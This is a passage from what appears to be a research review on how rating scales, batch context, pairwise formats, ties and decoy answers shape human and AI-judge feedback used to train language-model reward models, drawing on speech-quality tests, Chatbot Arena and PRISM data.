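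In one simulation, Brown and Matthews generated data entirely from rank comparisons with imperfect memory. When they fitted range-frequency theory to the data, they estimated w, the weight on range, at 0.95, which would normally mean that range matters almost exclusively. So the skew rules out only the simplest version of the rank theory, in which the batch is the whole sample and people remember every item equally well.

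It matters to anyone who uses the ratings whether a batch changes how much people value an item or only the number they give it. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* examined whether the sums people have recently seen change how they choose between gambles, such as a 60% chance of $4.00 and a 77% chance of $3.20. In a training phase, some participants saw mostly low sums and others mostly high ones, but the lowest and highest sums were the same for both groups. Everyone then chose between the same test gambles. Decision by sampling predicts that people who have just seen mostly low sums will value a moderate sum more highly and take more risks to win it. Data from 728 participants gave strong evidence against this prediction, both in their choices and in how strongly they said they preferred them.

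That result comes from a study of money that kept the range fixed, so it doesn't directly test range-equalizing bias. But it suggests that an effect on ratings doesn't necessarily carry over to choices. If the batch mostly changes how annotators use the scale, the order of responses within each batch should stay the same, and the problem arises when ratings from different batches are combined.

### Old voices beside new ones

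Adding better systems to a test also lowers the ratings of the others. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best example of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis contest, and had listeners rate them together with four modern systems. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the three old systems kept their order, but that a significant difference between two of them disappeared. The modern systems had compressed the old systems' ratings into a smaller part of the scale.

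Part of the drop may have come from outside the batch, because the two tests were nine years apart and listeners in 2022 had probably heard better synthetic voices in everyday life. Le Maguer, King and Harte also ran four experiments based on the 2013 contest. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre where two of them work, the presence of worse or better systems affected the scores. Rising expectations are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect.

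A system's average score hides larger changes in the scores of single recordings. In *AlignNet*, a paper on training one speech-quality model on several datasets, Pieper and Voran (2024) cite a recording whose score ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 across five experiments. They also report that 41% of the recordings in one of those experiments had their scores change by more than a point when listeners rated them in another.

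These figures come from Cooper and Yamagishi's five tests, so they are not independent confirmation. The listeners differed between the experiments, although Pieper and Voran write that only the range of conditions did. Each recording had only 4 to 12 ratings per test, and with four ratings, chance alone typically moves the average by about half a point. Only the 352 recordings from the top 11 systems could appear in all five tests, so a recording that moved by 2.7 points is probably one of the most extreme among them.

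Still, reward models learn from individual answers, so swings in the ratings of single recordings matter more for them than the averages of whole systems. If an answer is rated in only one batch, nobody can tell whether it would have scored two points higher in another.

### When the model improves between rounds

Developers often collect feedback on a language model in rounds. Annotators judge the current model's answers, the developers train on those judgments, and the next round uses the improved model's answers. The worst answers become less bad, as in Cooper and Yamagishi's narrower tests, and the best may get better, as in the Blizzard re-test. Both changes should lower the rating of an answer whose quality stays the same.

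Suppose the two batches in the worked example are two such rounds. The average rating would fall from 3.0 to 2.96, and the developer might conclude that training had achieved nothing, although the average quality had risen from 5 to 7.4. Combining the rounds causes a different problem. A reward model trained on both with squared error would learn a score of 3.4 for the answer of quality 7, the average of its two ratings, 4.0 and 2.8. It would learn 2.0 for the answer of quality 3, which appears only in the first round, and 1.9 for the answer of quality 6, which appears only in the second. The worse answer would get the higher score, even though both annotators ranked their own batches correctly.

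Speech researchers may have seen something similar happen slowly. The Tacotron 2 system had a MOS of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these figures aren't strictly comparable, because the listeners, sentences and training data all differed, but suggest that better competitors may have unintentionally narrowed the range of quality. In *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper (2025) warns that researchers can't simply combine data from separate MOS tests into a larger dataset. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which teams found it hard to predict ratings from a narrow test automatically.

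The shift could well be smaller for language models. Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners each took part in only one test, while an annotator who works through several rounds may remember the weak answers from the early ones. Detailed guidelines can also tie a mark to something specific, such as a factual error, instead of a general impression. And because prompts vary in difficulty, even a strong model gives some poor answers, which keeps the range wide. But new annotators hired for a late round will not have seen the early answers, which puts them in much the same position as the listeners in the top 6% test.

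The speech tests show that the effect can be large, but they can't tell us its size in language-model feedback. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that Chatbot Arena voters grew stricter, as range-equalizing bias predicts. But the voters had no fixed batch, so the data can't show whether the change came from the range of quality on the site or from experience outside it.

A developer could measure the shift by including some unchanged answers from the first round in the batches of every later round. Randomly assigning annotators to batches with or without the weakest answers would separate the effect of the range from a general rise in standards. If the old answers got lower ratings only in batches without the weakest answers, and annotators still preferred the same ones among them, the narrower range would have changed how annotators used the scale but not their preferences.

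## Do ratings and pairwise choices order the same answers alike?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can choose A over B and still put a higher value on B, so pairwise choices and ratings may order the same answers differently. Pairwise comparisons seem to offer a simple way around range-equalizing bias, because they have no rating scale for annotators to stretch. If they also put answers in the same order as ratings do, a developer could use whichever format is cheaper, or turn old ratings into training pairs by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner.

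### Why the order might change

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people judged pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble from the pair but put a higher price on the riskier one when they valued each gamble separately. This is called a preference reversal. A common explanation is that because a price is an amount of money, people who set one start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds.

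Christopher Hsee reported another kind of reversal in 1996, in which everyone gave the same type of response. People said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary, which Hsee called separate evaluation, offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the larger one. People who saw both, which he called joint evaluation, offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

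Ratings and pairwise comparisons of AI answers usually differ both in what the annotator gives, a score or a choice, and in how many answers the annotator sees. Suppose answer A makes three good points in clean prose, and answer B makes six good points but opens clumsily. A might get the higher rating when each answer is rated alone, because the rater has nothing to compare its three points with. B might still win the comparison, because its extra points are obvious next to A. Seeing answers side by side can also draw attention to the wrong things, such as one of two equally correct answers sounding more confident.

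### Where the 60% disagreement comes from

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings with pairwise choices on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared pairs of the same answers and could call them equal, but were asked to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5 also did both tasks, on a much larger scale. To compare the formats, the researchers converted the ratings into choices, counting the higher-rated answer as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

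Ratings and pairwise choices reportedly disagree on about 60% of pairs. The table gives the results for the 500 pairs that people judged, as percentages of all pairs.

| | Choosers: equal | Choosers: answer 1 | Choosers: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Raters: answer 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Raters: answer 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
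| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

Ratings and pairwise choices give the same result for 40.6% of pairs. For another 45%, one format produces a tie and the other a winner, which accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement. The remaining 14.2% are reversals, in which the raters favour one answer and the choosers the other. When both formats produce a winner, it is the same answer about 66% of the time.

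The observed 40.6% agreement is only slightly higher than the 33% or so expected by chance if ratings and choices were unrelated but each kept its observed share of each outcome (0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371). Among pairs where both formats produce a winner, chance agreement would be 50%.

People also disagree with each other within one format. In the pairwise task, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choice and the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices rises from 40.6% to 63.1%, since the 45% of cases where only one format gave "equal" count half. Ratings and choices therefore matched about as well as one person's choices matched other people's.

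The comparison isn't perfect, because the 63.1% comes from the combined judgments of three people on each side, which should be less noisy than one person's verdict. Changing the format may therefore have lowered agreement somewhat. But separate groups did the rating and the choosing, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the format rather than from differences between people. Rounding may also have created some of the ties, since the researchers rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number in a related analysis and may have done the same here.

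GPT-3.5's ratings and choices agreed at a similar rate, on 42% of 42,000 pairs, where chance would give about 38%. They favored opposite answers on only 8.9% of pairs. GPT-3.5 produced even more ties than people did. It rated most answers 5 or 6, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the answers.

Disagreements were more common when the answers were close in quality. The two ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when ratings and choices favored the same answer, and by 1.28 when they favored different ones. A few written explanations suggest that raters and choosers also paid attention to different things. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and both answers broke some of them. Raters gave the second answer a 2 because it broke so many. Two of the three choosers preferred it anyway, and one explained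 that the first answer was boring in comparison. Joint evaluation could cause this kind of change, but this is a single case, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters rewarding dense answers and choosers caring more about accuracy.

### When the same people rate and choose

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from Wang and colleagues, removes the difference between groups by having each annotator rate two answers and then choose between them, as in HelpSteer3. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When the overall verdict was a strong preference, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases.

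This is far closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but the two judgments were not independent. The annotators saw both answers while rating them, and chose between them right after writing down the ratings. Someone who has given the answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to pick the 2. The developers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removes a lot of noise.

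In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators' combined verdict still favoured one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices reveal differences too small for a 5-point scale. That is plausible, but random choices could also account for much of the 45.5%, because each pair had three to five annotators and they kept only the three most similar verdicts. If annotators saw no difference and picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. At least three would agree 62.5% of the time in a group of four, and always in a group of five.

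*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) combines ratings with joint evaluation in another way. Participants wrote a prompt, saw answers from up to four language models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Participants then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest and rated two of its answers at each turn. These answers were more alike than the first set and their scores were closer together, which suggests that people did not spread every set of answers over the whole slider.

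Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it shows how strong a preference is and because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the other way round. They acknowledge that the slider is more demanding and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. The converted ranking may also differ from the one the person would have given directly.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up experiment about two years later, compared ratings with rankings from 530 of the same participants. Each person talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and rated them on a slider. The highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between the order given by the ratings and the full ranking was 0.57, which means that roughly 79% of pairs were in the same order,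 if ties were rare.

The same person, judging the same conversations in one session, often gives a different favourite when the response format changes. But ordinary inconsistency could explain much of this, since nobody repeated the same task to measure it. The differences also mostly averaged out over all participants, and ratings and rankings put the four models in the same order. The top two models differed by a small but significant 1.46 points out of 100 in their ratings, but not significantly in their share of first places.

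### Is it the screen or the response?

In an extra test, Bansal and colleagues kept the 1-to-7 scale but showed both answers on one screen. The order of these ratings disagreed with the order from single-answer ratings 58% of the time, almost the same as the disagreement between ratings and choices. Seeing the second answer seems to matter more than switching from a number to a choice. However, the researchers did not report how often two sets of single-answer ratings disagree with each other, and that figure could be nearly as high.

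A translation experiment separates the two changes better. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same machine translations in three ways. For each translation, the same three people made the judgments all three ways. The table shows how much the translators agreed about which of two translations was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

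| What the translators did | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marked errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Chose the better of two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Showing translators a second translation clearly raised agreement for English to German, but only when they also marked errors. When they only chose the better translation, agreement was barely higher than with single translations. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing is harder because the translator has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. The differences for Chinese to English are small, and the datasets contained only a few hundred passages, so the pattern needs more evidence.

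The side-by-side screen had a larger effect on how consistently people marked errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67% if they saw them together. A translator who judges them separately can penalize one for an error and overlook it in the other, and this alone could reverse their order. All three methods still gave stable rankings of whole translation systems, so the disagreements were mainly about individual passages.

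In an experiment with paintings, experts agreed more when they compared works than when they rated them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three types of painting. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between the experts' rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the numbers. However, the rating scale had only five marks for 50 paintings, so the ratings contained many ties, and a finer scale might have produced more agreement.

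Zhao and colleagues conclude that comparisons order paintings more reliably than ratings do, but that ratings are still needed to show how good a painting is overall. The same reason applies to language models, since an annotator can prefer one answer to another even when both are terrible. The difference in reliability may not be the same size for language models, because the study used experts judging paintings on agreed criteria.

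### Does side-by-side judging favour style over substance?

Most of the evidence that ratings and pairwise choices order answers differently comes from AI judges. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on 319 pairs designed to mislead them. In each pair, one answer followed the instruction and the other looked better but did not. GPT-3.5 identified the correct answer 52.4% of the time when it scored each answer separately, and 36.1% of the time when it compared them directly. The gap was much smaller for the stronger GPT-4o, which was correct 87.8% of the time with separate scores and 85.9% with direct comparison.

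Jeong and colleagues read the models' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer, even though the model had chosen it. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 assess each answer separately before comparing them, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2%. The separate written justifications in HelpSteer3 may help human annotators in a similar way.

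On ordinary answers, GPT-4o matched human verdicts 69.4% of the time when it compared answers directly and 52.3% when it scored them separately. Ties may account for part of this gap, because two decent answers easily get the same whole-number score even when people prefer one. But the gap still suggests that a second answer provides useful context unless someone has designed it to mislead.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested surface features more directly. They made the answer that an AI judge had ranked lower sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference changed in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

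The low figure for scores doesn't necessarily mean that separate scoring is more accurate. In another test, which used pairs of answers designed to be equal in quality, the same judges gave both answers the same score 85 to 93% of the time. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will rarely change its preference, whether the rewrite is worthless or a real improvement. The researchers had no objective measure of answer quality in the 35% test, so some of the rewrites may have been real improvements.

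Later judges still order answers differently when they score them than when they choose between pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared scores and choices from 13 models. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent, with 77.7% agreement between its scores and choices on answers from six models of very different ability. The agreement fell to 41.5% when one capable model had written all the answers. That case is closer to reinforcement learning, where a reward model compares many answers from the same model.

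The format only partly explains that low figure. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-5-Chat's choices were inconsistent for 43.6% of the difficult pairs. Choices that are inconsistent this often can't agree closely with the judge's scores. People had trouble with these pairs too. In a small study with 20 graduate students, two people who saw the same difficult pair in opposite orders gave inconsistent verdicts 33.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for easy pairs.

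There is little evidence that judging answers side by side strengthens human annotators' surface biases. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers did not get higher ratings. All the answers were fairly short, which may have hidden an effect. In PRISM-X, people did favour length. An extra 100 characters in a model's first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that they would choose it, and longer conversations also got higher ratings. But participants saw all four models together in both formats, so the experiment can't show whether they would have cared less about length when judging each model alone.

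In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) simulated raters and found less bias with comparisons than with a majority vote on yes-or-no labels. Raters comparing two items don't have to agree on where "toxic" begins, for example. But the simulated raters gave each feature of an item the same weight in both formats, and Hsee's experiment shows that real people may not.

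### What happens after training

Even small changes to the labeling screen can affect the model trained on the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) used the five-layout tweet experiment in which Beck and colleagues later measured drift over a batch. In one layout, people marked hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, while in another they answered the same two questions on consecutive screens, with hate speech first. The share of labels marking a tweet as offensive rose from 51.6% with one screen to 58.8% with two.

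The researchers then trained one text classifier on each layout's labels. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four agreed with each other (0.86 to 0.90). It was also slightly less accurate on a test set that combined labels from all the layouts, at 77.2% against 79.2 to 80.2% for the others. The hate speech classifiers showed no such clear split. This experiment separated two questions about one tweet rather than two answers to one prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings and choices.

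HelpSteer2-Preference gives more direct evidence. Reward models trained on its ratings and on its strength-weighted choices scored about the same on RewardBench. Without the weights, the score for choices fell from 92.7% to 91.5%, so preference strength seems to matter more than the feedback format. Wang and colleagues also tried turning the ratings into pairs for Bradley–Terry training, but early results were disappointing. They suspect that people who rate answers have different expectations from people who compare them.

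The model trained on the ratings alone scored 93.0%. Training on the ratings first and the weighted choices second raised the score to 93.7%, and a further adjustment of the model's weights raised it to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two formats contain complementary information. But the gain is small, and the combined model also had more training. When they used unweighted choices in the second step, the score fell slightly, to 92.7%.

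Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices. For each of 553 new prompts, both models picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People judged these picks against answers from a stronger model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate, compared with picking an answer at random.

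| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on choices looked twice as good as training on ratings when people evaluated answers by choosing between them, but that advantage disappeared when people rated the answers. The 0.7-point lead for ratings in the second row means little, because chance alone can move a win rate by about two points with 553 prompts. Even the 5.9-point lead in the first row is not overwhelming evidence.

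The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 judged the results and the researchers used a different type of reward model. Each reward model did better when evaluated in the format used to train it. The one trained on choices scored 47.3% against 43.9% when GPT-3.5 chose between answers, and the one trained on ratings scored 47.7% against 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated them. The advantage remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the difference came from the data. GPT-3.5 had also supplied that data, which may have made training and evaluation match unusually closely. But a developer who evaluates a model only in the format used to train its reward model could overestimate how much the model has improved.

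## Can the other answers on the screen change which of two is preferred?

Many feedback tasks, including those behind InstructGPT and PRISM, show people more than two answers at once. A developer who splits these judgments into pairs for Bradley–Terry training assumes that people would have judged any two answers the same way without the others on the screen. Research on consumer choice suggests several ways this assumption can fail.

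### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose annotators choose between two answers to a factual question, each containing ten claims. Answer A has nine correct claims and is 400 words long. Answer B has seven correct claims and is 150 words long. Half the annotators choose A for its accuracy, and half choose B for its brevity. The table uses invented percentages to show how a third answer might change this split.

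| Third answer | Its accuracy and length | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| Slightly worse than A | 8 right, 450 words | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| More extreme than A | 10 right, 900 words | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Near-copy of A | 9 right, 400 words | 28% | 45% | 27% |

The slightly worse answer produces an attraction effect (also called a decoy effect). It is worse than A on both accuracy and length but better than B on accuracy, so hardly anyone picks it, but it makes A look good. The 900-word answer produces a compromise effect by making A the moderate option between two extremes. The near-copy produces a similarity effect because it appeals to the same people as A and so takes more votes from A than from B. The word "feline" did the same to "cat" in the pet example from Xu and colleagues.

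All three effects break IIA because they change the odds of A against B from one to one. As Liu and Trueblood define them in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, attraction and compromise also raise A's share of the choices. That breaks a weaker assumption called regularity, under which a new option can never make an existing one more popular. If every annotator had a fixed ranking of the answers, a new answer could take votes from A but never add any. A rise in A's share is therefore evidence that some people changed their judgment, while a similarity effect can occur even if nobody did.

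Attraction and compromise effects are not very reliable in people. Liu and Trueblood had about 200 online workers choose between small counting jobs that differed in the number of objects per task and the number of tasks. Adding a decoy made workers less likely to choose the job it should have favoured, and Liu and Trueblood describe this reversal as robust after a further experiment with consumer goods and gambles. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, cite two failures to replicate the attraction effect and a reply arguing that it does replicate when researchers keep the main features of the original design.

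No published study seems to have run a controlled decoy experiment in which people judge language-model answers. The results of consumer-choice experiments may not carry over well. Those experiments usually describe each option with two numbers, so people can see at a glance that the decoy is worse than the option it resembles. An annotator would have to read two long answers closely to notice that one is worse.

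The nearest human evidence comes from web search. *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Eickhoff, which found that crowd workers could rate a document as more relevant when they saw it beside a decoy. The paper then analysed two existing datasets of search behaviour and found that documents with a decoy were more likely to get a click and had higher usefulness scores. But decoys did not appear at random in those datasets, so documents with and without them may have differed in other ways.

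### Related models on Chatbot Arena

There is much more evidence about similarity, because many language models are near-copies of each other. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used this similarity to test Luce's choice axiom, which is IIA applied to choice probabilities. Their main dataset was 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024.

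Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't be used to measure how a third answer would affect the choice between them. They can be used to test whether one score per model is enough to predict the votes. If it is, how often model A beats B and how often B beats C determine how often A beats C.

Bakshi and colleagues sorted the pairs of models using public names and documentation. Some pairs were versions of one model from different dates, some were different sizes from one generation, and some were models of different generations from the same lab. The rest were unrelated. They then added a multiplier k for each type of relationship to the Bradley–Terry formula, where s is a model's overall score:

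P(A over B) = sigmoid(k × (s(A) − s(B)))

For unrelated models, k is 1, and a larger k means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. Leaving out ties, Bakshi and colleagues estimated k at 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

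A newer set of 135,634 votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they differed significantly from 1, but each estimate was imprecise. Correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes in the main dataset compare unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one.

People can separate similar models more clearly than different ones. Suppose a voter dislikes a chatty tone. If both models are equally chatty, the tone doesn't affect the vote, and the voter judges the few things that differ. If only one is chatty, the voter's taste can outweigh a difference in quality, and because tastes vary across voters, this pulls the win rate towards 50%.

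This fits Sun and colleagues' account of Bradley–Terry, because when an annotator's personal deviations for two answers are correlated, the difference between those deviations varies less. If the deviations are uncorrelated for unrelated models and have correlation ρ for related ones, then k is roughly 1/√(1 − ρ), so a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47. Measured similarity also predicted more one-sided votes, and similar wording and formatting predicted them better than similar meaning did.

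Related models also tied more often. Ties made up 44% of the votes between versions and 35% of those between unrelated models. These figures apparently include "both are bad" votes, since ordinary ties are only 18.7% of all Arena votes. For versions, k falls to 1.21 in a statistical model that includes every tie and rises to 1.43 in one that includes only ordinary ties. The estimates for sizes and for other models from the same lab hardly change.

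### Menus of two to four answers

PRISM makes it possible to look at larger menus. To describe them, Bakshi and colleagues used the nested logit, a model in which similar options share a group called a nest. People act as if they first chose between the nest and the options outside it, and then picked an option within the nest. Suppose A and a near-copy A′ share a nest, and B is unrelated:

P(B) = e^s(B) / (e^s(B) + (e^(s(A)/λ) + e^(s(A′)/λ))^λ)

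The parameter λ normally lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the nest has no effect and IIA holds. As λ approaches 0, A and A′ are treated more like a single option. If all three scores are zero, B's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is a third when λ is 1 and close to a half when λ is near 0. When λ is 0.59, B gets 40% and the two similar answers get 30% each. When only A and A′ are on the screen, the formula for choosing within the nest reduces to the Arena formula with k = 1/λ.

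Bakshi and colleagues analysed 7,990 opening turns in PRISM. In each turn, a participant saw two to four answers from models drawn at random from a pool of 21, and the highest-rated answer counted as the choice. This is fairly close to an experiment, because only chance decided whether a related model's answer was also on the screen.

The researchers also checked whether ratings on the same screen rose and fell together. They first adjusted each rating for its model's average and spread, so that the ratings of two good models wouldn't appear correlated just because both models were good.

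| Relationship | Correlation of ratings | λ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 0.50 | 0.59 (0.33 to 0.87) |
| Sizes from one generation | 0.27 | 1.06 (0.83 to 1.32) |
| Other models from one lab | 0.33 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.16) |
| Unrelated | 0.14 | – |

Ratings of related models were more strongly correlated in every group, but people's choices clearly departed from IIA only for versions of the same model. Even this result is narrow, because PRISM has just two pairs of versions and the effect was clear for only one, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. When both were on the screen, the odds that people preferred an unrelated model's answer to a given version's answer were about 1.5 times as high as when neither of the compared answers had a relative on the screen (log-odds +0.40, interval 0.08 to 0.69). Across both pairs of versions, the odds were about 1.2 times as high, with an interval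 that includes no effect.

### Shared strengths or a changed judgment?

The PRISM result could occur without anyone changing their judgment of the answers. Claude 2.0 and 2.1 may do well on the same prompts and appeal to the same people. If so, an answer from an unrelated model wins mostly when both Claude answers are weak, so adding Claude 2.1 mainly takes votes from Claude 2.0.

Bakshi and colleagues calculated how large a shift the correlated ratings alone would produce. For versions, they predicted +0.20 in log-odds, close to the +0.22 they observed after removing menus with a tie for first place. Shared strengths are therefore enough to explain the shift. However, people gave those ratings with all the answers in view, so seeing two similar answers together may have led them to rate both similarly. PRISM has no ratings of the same answers shown alone.

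Bakshi and colleagues controlled the comparison set better in an experiment with AI judges. They showed four language models answers to 200 prompts, keeping two answers, A and B, fixed and varying the third. Replacing an unrelated third answer with one from a close relative of the model that wrote A raised the odds of choosing B over A by about 10% when the researchers pooled the prompts (log-odds +0.10, interval 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 3%, with an interval that includes zero.

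This suggests that much of the pooled effect comes from related models being strong and weak on the same prompts. IIA could fail in the combined data even if it held on every prompt. But two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, showed a shift of about 13% within prompts, so the third answer may have changed their judgments.

Reward models score each answer for a particular prompt, so a failure caused by combining prompts does not necessarily affect them. But their training pairs often contain two answers from the same model, which are about as closely related as answers can be. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. They estimated k at 1.17 for two summaries from the same model, but at only 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training reward models. They consider the result inconclusive.

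### Two good answers or two bad ones

With only two answers on the screen, the feedback can also fail to record how good they are overall. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so from a forced choice the model learns that A beat B, but not whether A was good. The table shows what different response formats would record if A were slightly better in both cases.

| Response format | Two good answers | Two bad answers |
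|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | A |
| Choice with a tie option | A or tie | A or tie |
| Strength scale | A slightly better | A slightly better |
| Choice with a "both bad" option | A | Both bad |
| Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | 5 and 4 | 2 and 1 |

A "both bad" option lets voters judge absolute quality as well as choose between answers. In a simple model from Chen and colleagues, each voter has a minimum acceptable quality and rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it. A "both bad" vote therefore puts an upper limit on the quality of both answers but doesn't record which was less bad. A vote for A also doesn't show whether B was acceptable.

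The growing share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena suggests that the minimum quality voters accept can change over time. These votes replaced votes for a winner, whose share fell by 1.62 percentage points a month for the same pair of models, while the share of ties hardly changed. A developer who discards "both are bad" votes before fitting a Bradley–Terry model would therefore lose a larger share of comparisons each month, even if the models being compared stayed the same.

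In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues tell annotators to select "Neither response is valid" only when both answers deserve a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2 and there is no point in picking a winner. If both answers could be better but neither has a critical error, annotators must still choose. This keeps more comparisons than Arena's looser "both are bad" button, and the separate ratings preserve some information about overall quality. But the range effects found in listening tests could still affect those ratings.

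Ties are harder to interpret because they depend on the question as well as on how closely matched the models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena were most common between closely matched models, which fits the usual reading that tied answers are about equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), GPT-4.1 graded 3,000 Arena questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, perhaps because almost any model can answer them correctly. A tie on such a question doesn't mean that the two models are equally capable.

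Leaving ties out also makes preferences look stronger than they are. If 60 people choose A, 40 choose B and 100 call it a tie, A wins 60% of the decisive votes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side lowers A's share to 55%.

A strength scale distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one, but it also records only the difference between two answers. "Much better" can describe an excellent answer compared with a decent one, or a poor answer compared with nonsense.

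### Decoys and AI judges

Researchers have tested decoys much more directly on language models than on human annotators. In an early study, *Instructed to Bias* by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), models chose between products with different prices and quality ratings. Adding a decoy made some models more likely to choose the option it was meant to favour, as it does with people, and others less likely. But the human-like effect often appeared or grew stronger after instruction tuning.

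Valkanova and Yordanov found a more consistent effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters. In one example, candidate A had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while candidate B had six and three. The decoy had two and five, which is worse than A, the target, on both counts but better than B on patient care. The researchers tried every order of the candidates. Adding a decoy made GPT-3.5 choose the target more often in all six occupations, and the increase for GPT-4 was significant in five. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, favouring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications.

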